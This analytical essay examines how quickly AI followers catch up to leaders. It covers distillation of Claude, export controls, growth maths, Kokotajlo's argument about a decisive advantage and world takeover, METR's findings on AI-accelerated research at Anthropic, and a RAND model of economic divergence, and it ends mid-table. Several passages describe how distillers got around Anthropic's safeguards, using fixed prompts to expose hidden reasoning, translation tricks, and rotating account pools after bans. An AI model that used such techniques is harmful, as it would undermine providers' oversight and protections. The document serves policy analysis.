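According to Anthropic, distillation transfers general reasoning as well as the particular skills in the exchanges. In its experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about them. If this is right, a leader can't protect a dangerous ability just by refusing to answer questions about it. But the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with such tasks are not copied. The distilled model learns to solve problems from Claude's answers, and much of the protection is in separate filters and account checks on Anthropic's servers.

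A follower also can't distil a model it has no access to. Distillation doesn't provide the chips needed to train the student and serve it to customers, or the research that will produce the teacher's successor. A company that relied on distillation alone would therefore have to wait for each new teacher. Its model would probably do best on the kinds of tasks the company had asked the teacher about. A White House memo of April 2026, reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warned that distilled models can appear comparable on *select* benchmarks. That would fit the open models' longer lag on private tests, though tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

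### Why matching costs less than leading

Even without help from the leader, a follower that arrives later can reach a given level with less computing, because algorithms and data have improved. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It scores 126 on the capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scores 146.

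Estimates of the speed of this fall vary widely. Epoch has put it at about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for matching a level somebody has already reached. The higher figures probably include help from the leader, such as distilled data, as well as better algorithms.

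Comparing a single pair of models is a poor way to estimate the rate of progress, because developers differ in efficiency at any one time and the comparison mixes that difference with progress. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the estimated training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score would fall implausibly fast, by nearly 4,000-fold in a year.

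It matters which estimate is right, because the rate determines how much a shortage of chips delays a follower. Suppose the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of *r* each year, and a follower has 1/*k* of the computing power that the leader used to get there. If the follower learns of every improvement at once, it reaches that level after

log *k* / log *r* years.

| Follower's computing power | Lag at 6-fold a year | Lag at 16-fold | Lag at 60-fold |
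|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

Grogan cites an academic estimate that the cost of training a frontier model rises about 2.4-fold a year. At Epoch's rate, a follower one year behind pays a sixth of what the leader paid a year ago. The leader now pays 2.4 times as much as it did then, so the follower's bill is about a fourteenth of the leader's. Followers can therefore afford to stay in the race, but these savings don't help them take the lead, because they would then have to pay for frontier development themselves, including the experiments that fail.

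### How much the brakes have slowed followers

Secrecy about methods seems to delay followers by months rather than years, as it did for o1-preview. Hiding the reasoning traces helps only partly. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request, and another company asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab then launched a larger campaign using the few that had worked.

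Customers also get around bans. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers do. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split subscriptions among several customers. They also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers, who can then train on Claude's answers without querying Claude themselves. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

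Keeping a model off general sale works better. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. Strong safeguards can also divert a follower to an older model. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced publicly sold model, but gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But the NSA, CISA and FBI believe that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3.

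In June 2026 the US government imposed a stricter control, barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it lifted the controls after about two weeks. Uren thinks controls like these probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models. They ended too soon for anyone to measure an effect, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after they were lifted. A lasting ban would take away much of the revenue that pays for the next model, so slowing followers this way would cost a company far more than a state.

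Since 2022, the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese models for which Epoch AI has firmer estimates took about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, at least eleven times as many. The controls probably account for part of that difference, and thrift may too. According to the table above, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be 7 to 15 months behind. China's average lag has been seven months, at the low end of that range, so either the faster efficiency estimates are more accurate or Chinese companies make up for missing chips in other ways.

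By the same rough arithmetic, further controls that halved a follower's computing power would add two to five months to its lag. That would fall well short of stopping the follower, but it would be a large addition to a lag of seven months. Nobody has measured the real effect of controls, because we can't observe how China would have progressed without them.

Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that Chinese progress does not prove they have failed, since much of it comes from American models and large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. Training the student model does seem to need them, but the teacher model runs in American data centres. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the controls would become essentially useless if China developed good chips of its own, but could still buy time if it is catching up through distillation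 or theft.

High costs keep most companies away from the frontier. In Grogan's figures, the estimated cost of a training run rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to around $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. But the cost of the largest runs overstates the barrier, because OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and got a better model by doing more training afterwards.

### If scaling slows down

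*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, Caputo considered what would happen if this stage stopped bringing gains. The leaders would be stuck at what he calls the pretraining frontier, and others would catch up to them. The leaders would need fewer of the scarce training chips, which would then become cheaper. Researchers would leave to start their own companies, and investors would spread their money over many small investments instead of backing one giant.

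The arithmetic supports him. If the frontier stood still, even a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would reach it in one to two and a half years. But this assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, which it might not, because followers get many of their improvements from the leaders.

Events since then have not tested Caputo's first prediction, which applies to a real halt, because progress as a whole did not slow down. Caputo also noted that companies could find something else to scale up, such as the computing a model uses while it reasons, or artificial training data, and that the richest companies would then keep their advantage. Events have been closer to this second scenario. Many companies, most of them Chinese, are now just below the frontier, but American companies still set the records on Epoch's index.

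### If AI systems do the research

Kokotajlo expects diffusion to weaken for a different reason, which is that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at a human pace. If AI systems made research 100 times faster, a secret that took six months to get out would be badly out of date by the time rivals learned it. He also expects fewer leaks, because once AI systems do the research, hardly any people will know the important secrets and rivals won't be able to place human spies on the research team. He thinks it would be much easier to stop the AI systems in one data centre from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people, and that a leader with better AI would also be harder to hack.

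He is probably right about staff and spies, as long as the AI systems do what their owner wants. But the argument about speed depends on the follower having only human engineers. A follower with nearly equal AI could also copy faster, and it would start with clues the inventor did not have. How much this helps depends on how good the follower's AI is by then. A system six months behind might be far too slow if most of the progress came in those six months.

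The largest known flows of 2026 also needed no insiders. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day through an ordinary paid service. Alibaba also used Claude for its own research, including work on model architecture and reinforcement learning environments. If leaders sell AI systems that can do research, followers can pay to use them for their own research and don't have to steal findings.

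Kokotajlo's prediction therefore depends mostly on whether leaders keep selling their best systems. Anthropic has kept Mythos off general sale, and the known distillation campaigns have not involved it. A company can withhold its best model for a while if its second-best still earns enough, but a competitor may sell a model as good as the withheld one and take its customers. A government that controlled the only leading project would need the income less, and could withhold its best system for as long as it was willing to pay for the research itself.

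## What faster progress does to a small lead

A follower can stay exactly four months behind the leader for ten years while the difference in capability between their systems grows. This happens if progress speeds up, because the leader then gets more done in the last four months than it did in the first four. "The gap stays small" could therefore refer to the time lead, the capability ratio or the difference between two scores, and one of these can grow while another shrinks.

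### Steady doubling

The simplest case is progress at a constant percentage rate. If capability doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months the leader has 2^(t/d) times what it started with. A follower on the same path but *L* months later has 2^((t−L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives

capability ratio = 2^(L/d).

The ratio does not depend on the date *t*, so it stays constant as long as the doubling time does. When the doubling time falls, the same lead in months gives a larger ratio.

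| Capability doubles every | Ratio for a 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.19 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 1.41 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 128 |

If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a follower would have to cut its lag from four months to one to keep the ratio at 2. Faster progress also turns a fixed lag into a larger gap on Epoch's index, although scores there rise by a steady number of points instead of doubling. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If everybody's pace doubled and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would be about 16 points.

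A model that can complete software tasks twice as long as its rival can is not necessarily twice as useful in a laboratory or a war, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much a lead is worth.

### Growth that feeds on itself

AI companies use their models to develop the next ones, so the doubling time might itself keep falling. In a simple model of this, the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability: AI that is twice as capable makes progress twice as fast. The absolute growth is that rate times the current level, so capability *C* appears twice:

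dC/dt = kC², which gives C = 1/(k(T − t)).

Here *k* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting two years before *T*, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, and the third three months.

A follower on the same curve, delayed by *L*, has 1/(k(T + L − t)). The ratio is then

(T + L − t)/(T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t).

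| Time left before *T* | Ratio for a 3-month lead | Ratio for a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.125 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3.3 |
| 1 month | 4 | 8 |
| 1 week | about 14 | about 31 |

The follower is no further behind in time in the last row than in the first. Two years before *T*, an advantage of one eighth could easily fall within a capability index's margin of error, and people could reasonably call the race a tie, but nobody would call it a tie in the last month.

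Real growth has to leave this curve before *T*, because nothing physical becomes infinite. The last week would have to contain endlessly many doublings, the later ones taking seconds, while training runs take weeks and new data centres take years. Long before that, whatever AI can't speed up would start to set the pace. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

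1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With 90% of the work done instantly and the rest unchanged, research goes ten times as fast and no faster. Anthropic has already run into a version of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

Growth could also level off if the trend turns out to be an S-curve, or if energy and chips run short. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has considered this scenario but thinks it unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is fairly weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth.

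The peak ratio depends on when the leader leaves the curve. Suppose the leader follows the curve until one month before *T* and then stops improving, with a follower three months behind. The ratio peaks at 4, then returns to 1 over the next three months as the follower reaches the same ceiling. Including the time before the peak, the leader is at least twice as capable for four months. A self-accelerating race that ends at a ceiling therefore gives the leader a period of superiority, which it loses unless it uses it to stay ahead.

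### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that a single project could still end up able to take over the world. In the tidied version that he published later, the argument has four main steps:

1. For much of history, a technological lead of 30 years was not enough for world domination. During and after the Industrial Revolution, it was.
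2. This suggests that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, 30 years becomes 3 to 0.3 years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and one could exist in AI.
4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years.

He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would gain this ability, but that a project with the ability might well choose not to use it.

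For the first step he relied mostly on military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He also guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to fight the whole world of 1910, would have had roughly a 90% chance of winning. That is doubtful, because its tanks and aircraft would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 could not supply. The examples also come from great powers, which already had a large share of the world's people and factories. A company starts out far smaller and would presumably need a longer lead, so the range of 0.3 to 3 years fits states better.

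The second step is a conjecture, and today's gaps meet its threshold of 30 years of industrial-era progress only under strong assumptions. AI would have to speed up progress about 51-fold for China's average lag of seven months to amount to that much, and more than 200-fold for the seven weeks that an American company typically spends at the top of Epoch's index.

For the fourth step, Kokotajlo used a toy model of research. Each project finds ideas and either publishes them or keeps them private. Every project can use the published ideas, but only the finder can use a private one. The project with the most private ideas therefore has the most ideas overall, even if the rest of the world finds far more. This is a good answer to the claim that a leader must out-invent everybody else combined.

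He supported the model with two examples. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. By 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered. So a project can apparently keep a secret for a while and go for years without selling much.

In the scenario he considered plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. One is a year ahead, but leaks and spies cut its lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so he either assumed a further acceleration or made a mistake. With the lower figures, six months reaches the 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

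Kokotajlo also considered whether the other projects might unite and shut the leader out of their research. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project that could gain a decisive advantage.

### His correction

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the fourth step because Kokotajlo had confused leads measured in private ideas with leads measured in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, the same number of private ideas gives a lead only a tenth as long, so the leader needs ten times as many to stay a year ahead.

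He compares two projects that keep everything private to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If each car's speed rises by 3 metres per second every second, the cars have covered 150 and 73.5 metres ten seconds after the first one starts, and 600 and 433.5 metres after 20 seconds. The gap can correctly be described as growing, shrinking or unchanged, because the distance between the cars has more than doubled, the ratio of the distances they have covered has fallen from 2.0 to 1.4, and the first car is still three seconds ahead.

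Real projects also use ideas that others found. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public discoveries, which help its rival equally. Its lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

In a made-up example, the follower has 1,000 ideas, all public, and the leader has the same 1,000 plus 100 private ones. The public stock grows by 100 a year, so the leader is one year ahead. Then everybody becomes ten times as productive. Over the next year, the public stock grows by 1,000, and the leader finds one private idea for every nine public ones, or 111. The leader now has 211 private ideas, more than twice as many as before, but the follower can gain that many in two and a half months.

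The same model shows where this ends. If *q* is the private share of the leader's new ideas, then each new public idea adds one to the follower's total and 1/(1 − q) to the leader's. Over time, the leader's total approaches

1 / (1 − q)

times the follower's. The speed of progress does not appear in this formula at all. It does affect the time lead, which the last two columns give for ideas that double every year and every four months.

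| Private share of the leader's new ideas | Leader's ideas relative to the follower's | Time lead, yearly doubling | Time lead, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 1.43 | 6.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 2 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 10 | 40 months | 13 months |

The model assumes that the follower uses every public idea immediately, which favors the gradualist claim, but also that the follower finds no private ideas of its own, which counts against it. But the model explains why the earlier formulas looked so alarming. They assumed that the follower's lag in months stays the same however fast the leader goes, which is what happens when each project relies on its own ideas. When most ideas are public, a general speed-up shortens the lag and the ratio stays modest.

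Much therefore depends on how much of the progress is private. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage would be likely if one company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the toy model, that company would have 43% more ideas than its follower, which might or might not be decisive. Rival states probably keep a larger share of their progress private than do companies in one city that hire each other's staff.

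One commenter on the correction repeated the point that leaks and spying may speed up less than technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He would predict only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in the past.

### Which unit matters for domination

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, regardless of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model janky. He thought a better one would use ideas. He hoped for historical data, which he didn't have, showing that the number of years needed for domination had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas produced per year.

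His second step already measures progress in ideas rather than years, since it treats 30 years at the old pace and three years at ten times the pace as the same amount of progress. Measured this way, a leader that starts with three years' worth of ideas at the old pace needs 30 years' worth, and it does not get them just because the whole world speeds up.

But a leader can't dominate anyone with a stock of ideas until it has turned them into weapons, products or attacks, and that takes time. Domination therefore needs a ratio that is large enough and lasts long enough. In the example with the ceiling, the leader was at least twice as capable for four months. That is long enough for a cyber attack that takes days, but not for building an air force. The more of the work that has to happen in factories, the more the lead in months matters. A state that already has an air force might only have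 to update its software, so it could exploit a short period of superiority that would be useless to a company.

The commenters also distinguished a broad advantage, across many capabilities, from a tall one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. If every field has easy discoveries that are made first, progress in a field comes in a burst once somebody works out how to approach it. A leader with 11% more ideas overall might then be far ahead in one field for a few months, which is what worries Sotala.

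### Whether AI research already speeds itself up

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's own research AI does, using a scale from Epoch that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and it worked fully autonomously in no area that Anthropic measured.

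These numbers are less reliable than they look. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, and that no standard method exists.

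Even if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the pace, AI would also have to save a lot of time on tasks that people still lead.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, until the end of October 2026, where they saw internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

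The estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident the company did not get this acceleration by scaling up training compute faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is hard to believe as a measure of research progress, but it is consistent with a doubling. By Amdahl's law, research goes twice as fast if 55% of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same. People may also overrate how much a tool helps them.

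METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. But humans still direct the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to know by how much. He reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

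Public results show much less acceleration. The best score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, perhaps partly because Anthropic had not released its newest models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

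Anthropic may also be different from its competitors. When METR included the models of all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If Anthropic had gained points 1.9 times as fast as its rivals for a year, it would have gained about 13 more than they did, or nearly 11 months of progress at the usual rate. The released models show no such shift, and OpenAI had the top score on Epoch's index in September 2026.

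*Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, gives more reasons for caution. It suggests that the model's jump on Anthropic's index might be temporary, because the model was larger than its predecessors, and that Anthropic may optimise more for its own benchmarks than for Epoch's. METR's finding about compute weakens the worry about size, but the worry about benchmarks remains because METR's main measurement uses the same index.

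Even a real doubling would not show that progress has become self-reinforcing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, around the time reasoning models appeared. Self-improving AI isn't needed to explain that speedup, and the pace then stayed at its new level. The doubling at Anthropic could be another one-time increase like this.

It could also be the beginning of the curve that goes to infinity at *T*. On that curve the growth rate is 1/(T − t), so if the pace rises *r*-fold over 12 months, *T* is 12/(r − 1) months away at the end of them. A doubling puts *T* a year away. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 puts it anywhere from 40 months to six months away, so the estimate is far too imprecise for a forecast, even if the curve is the right one. To tell a step from a curve, observers would need to see the pace double again, in less time than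 the first doubling took.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating more work to AI, with enough computing power, could eventually produce a system that designs its own successor, though it does not present this as inevitable. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bear on whether faster progress would widen the gap between the leaders. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also worried about giving others a roadmap. The withheld information consists of private ideas in Kokotajlo's sense, and Anthropic evidently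 believes that its competitors lack some of them and could use them.

If such ideas drive most of the acceleration, the private share is high and the leader could extend its lead. If the speed-up comes mostly from having a good model to delegate to, competitors with nearly equal models and customers who can buy access to one should get most of it too. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with some mixture of the two, but it doesn't show the proportions. The evidence that might show them is in the part Anthropic removed.

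## When an economic lead between countries grows by itself

A country can pull away from its rivals economically even if its AI research is no faster than theirs. If it uses AI more widely, it may earn more, spend the extra income on chips and data centres, and then be able to use even more AI. The economic gap between two countries could widen in this way even if their models are nearly equal.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, works out when one bloc of countries' economic lead over another would grow by itself. He calls such a lead a *decisive economic advantage* if the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. This depends more on whether the lead is growing or shrinking than on its size. A leader that is twice as rich does not have this advantage if the follower is catching up, but one that is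 10% richer may have it if its lead keeps growing whatever the follower does.

### Four gaps between two blocs

The model tracks four gaps between the leading bloc and the follower: technology (how good each bloc's AI and production methods are), deployment (how much of the work AI does), hardware (chips, data centres and electricity) and other capital, such as factories. Together these determine the gap in income per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 is a tie, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

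Call the gaps *x* (technology), *z* (deployment), *h* (hardware), *κ* (other capital) and *y* (income). The leader begins with a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. Once that has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

y = 0.3·κ + 0.7·(x + min(z, h))

| Symbol | Meaning | Values tried | Basis for the values |
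|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up by copying, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates for automated AI research |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as markets fill up and others imitate | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as others build their own | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
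| β | How much the leader's technology improves from using AI on a large scale | 0 to 1 | No evidence yet |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | No evidence yet |
| μ | How much of an income lead goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Extra spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No evidence yet |

If λx is −0.15 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves every 4.6 years. The expression min(z, h) means the leader learns and earns only from AI it has the hardware to run. Hardware is *spare* when the deployment lead is no larger than the hardware lead, and *scarce* when the deployment lead is larger.

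A lead in technology and deployment raises a country's income further once the country builds more of other capital, such as factories and machines. Suppose the lead makes the country twice as productive as the follower. Its income is only about 1.6 times the follower's without the extra capital, but twice the follower's with it. In one version of the model, the leader builds this capital immediately. In another, it closes only 7% to 12% of the remaining capital gap each year.

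### The two conditions for divergence

Suppose the leader has spare hardware and a deployment lead of *z*. Using more AI improves its technology, and the follower's copying holds the resulting technology gap to about βz/|λx|. That gap adds ρ times as much to deployment each year, while imitation and saturation remove |λz|·z. The lead therefore grows if

βρ > λxλz.

This is the *development flywheel*, in which using AI more improves it, which leads to more use. Even when λx is negative, the flywheel can widen a lead faster than diffusion narrows it, so the lead can grow by itself without any self-improving research.

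When hardware is scarce, wanting to deploy more AI does not help. The leader has to earn the money for more hardware first, so the loop runs from income to hardware to better technology and back to income. The lead grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Both conditions apply when λx is negative. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself and the blocs diverge in either case. Slow investment in other capital delays the effect on income but does not change either inequality.

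Sytsma's "stable gap" example shows how much depends on hardware. In this example, λx, λz and λh are each −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

| | Strength of the loop | Strength of the forces against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare hardware | βρ = 0.08 | λxλz = 0.0225 | The blocs diverge |
| Scarce hardware | βμ = 0.01 | λx(λh + μ) = 0.015 | The blocs converge |

With scarce hardware, the gaps close so slowly, eventually halving about every 32 years, that the example looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. With spare hardware, they would double about every five years. Because the gaps are measured in logarithms, a leader with twice the follower's income would go on to have four times as much, and then 16 times.

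That could not last with these values, because the leader invests too little of its income in hardware. Its deployment lead would grow towards more than three times its hardware lead, but hardware would become scarce long before then, and the blocs would start to converge.

A modest increase in investment would reverse this. If μ rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the hardware loop's strength is 0.014 against 0.012, and the lead grows even though hardware is scarce. On the model's scale, this increase is roughly equivalent to raising extra spending on AI infrastructure from 5% to 7% of GDP. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back or help it keep its lead, depending on how much it reinvests.

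### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges above. He varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment in other capital, and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment: blocs converge | Fast investment: 100-fold gap | Slow investment: blocs converge | Slow investment: 100-fold gap |
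|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

If two blocs had equal populations but a hundredfold gap in income per person, a leader that put 10% of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income on it every year. To open that gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. An earlier RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), found growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045, but only for economies in which AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

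The runs that neither converge nor reach a hundredfold gap count as diverging, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Many countries have remained independent despite larger gaps.

Runs in which technology reinforces itself (a positive λx) produce 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The loop through hardware accounts for 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel for two. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma explains that the flywheel is rare because it needs a very narrow set of conditions. The inequality itself is easy to satisfy. At the middle of the ranges, with λx negative, βρ is 0.25 and λxλz is only 0.034. But hardware rarely stays spare while deployment grows that fast.

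The length of the head start mainly affects how large the gap becomes and hardly affects whether the blocs diverge. This result is built into the equations, because each gap grows or shrinks in proportion to the existing gaps. Doubling the starting gaps therefore doubles every later gap without changing whether it grows or shrinks. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the follower fell further behind, a lead that would otherwise keep growing could level off at a large size.

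Within this model, keeping the gap small delays domination but does not prevent it. At the growth rate in the "stable gap" example with spare hardware, a 10% income lead would take about 29 years to become hundredfold, and a twofold lead about 14 years, if the hardware stayed spare. If the gaps instead grew at 0.5 a year, the highest λx that Sytsma tried, these times would be about eight and four years. A follower that starts close behind therefore has perhaps twice as long to respond, but it has to use that time to weaken the loop, because the lead will not shrink by itself.

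### Why these are not probabilities

The table's figure of about a 50% chance of a hundredfold gap is not a forecast, because it depends on the range assumed for λx. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62.5% of the runs. A positive λx means that technology reinforces itself, and all of those runs diverge.

About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a negative λx, and only 82 of these, or about 5%, reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78% of the runs with a positive λx. Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) a 10% chance, and accepts all the other ranges, should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

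The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on guesses. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software now improves by about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, which is a doubling every six months, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times as fast. He takes fourfold, which adds three times the present rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after others have copied what they can:

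0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

Nobody has measured how much of the speed-up would remain, which is close to Kokotajlo's question about how many of a leader's ideas stay private. If a tenth remained, the limit would be 0.21, and only about 41% of the draws would be self-reinforcing.

The calculation also has a mismatch, because it gives the speed at which the gap widens, while λx is multiplied by the existing gap. The two agree only when *x* is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A λx of 0.5 widens the gap more slowly than the calculation implies when the lead is smaller than this, and faster when it is larger.

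Even without self-reinforcing technology, the assumed ranges make a lead almost as likely to grow as not. With scarce hardware and a negative λx, the middle values give a loop strength of about 0.026, compared with 0.028 for the forces opposing it. Somewhat under half of these runs therefore diverge, and few do so quickly. The range for β is still a guess, so better evidence about learning from deployment could easily shift the result in either direction.

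The model also leaves out AI accidents, political upheaval and war, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Sytsma shows that a self-reinforcing lead is still possible if people remain useful. But as long as AI does only a small part of the work, differences in deployment affect income less, which weakens the loops.

### When the follower tries to stop it

Sytsma also tests two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research, restricts its access to hardware and makes it harder to turn income into more hardware. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, so the leader earns and learns less. The figures show how many of the hundredfold gaps each policy prevents.

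| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
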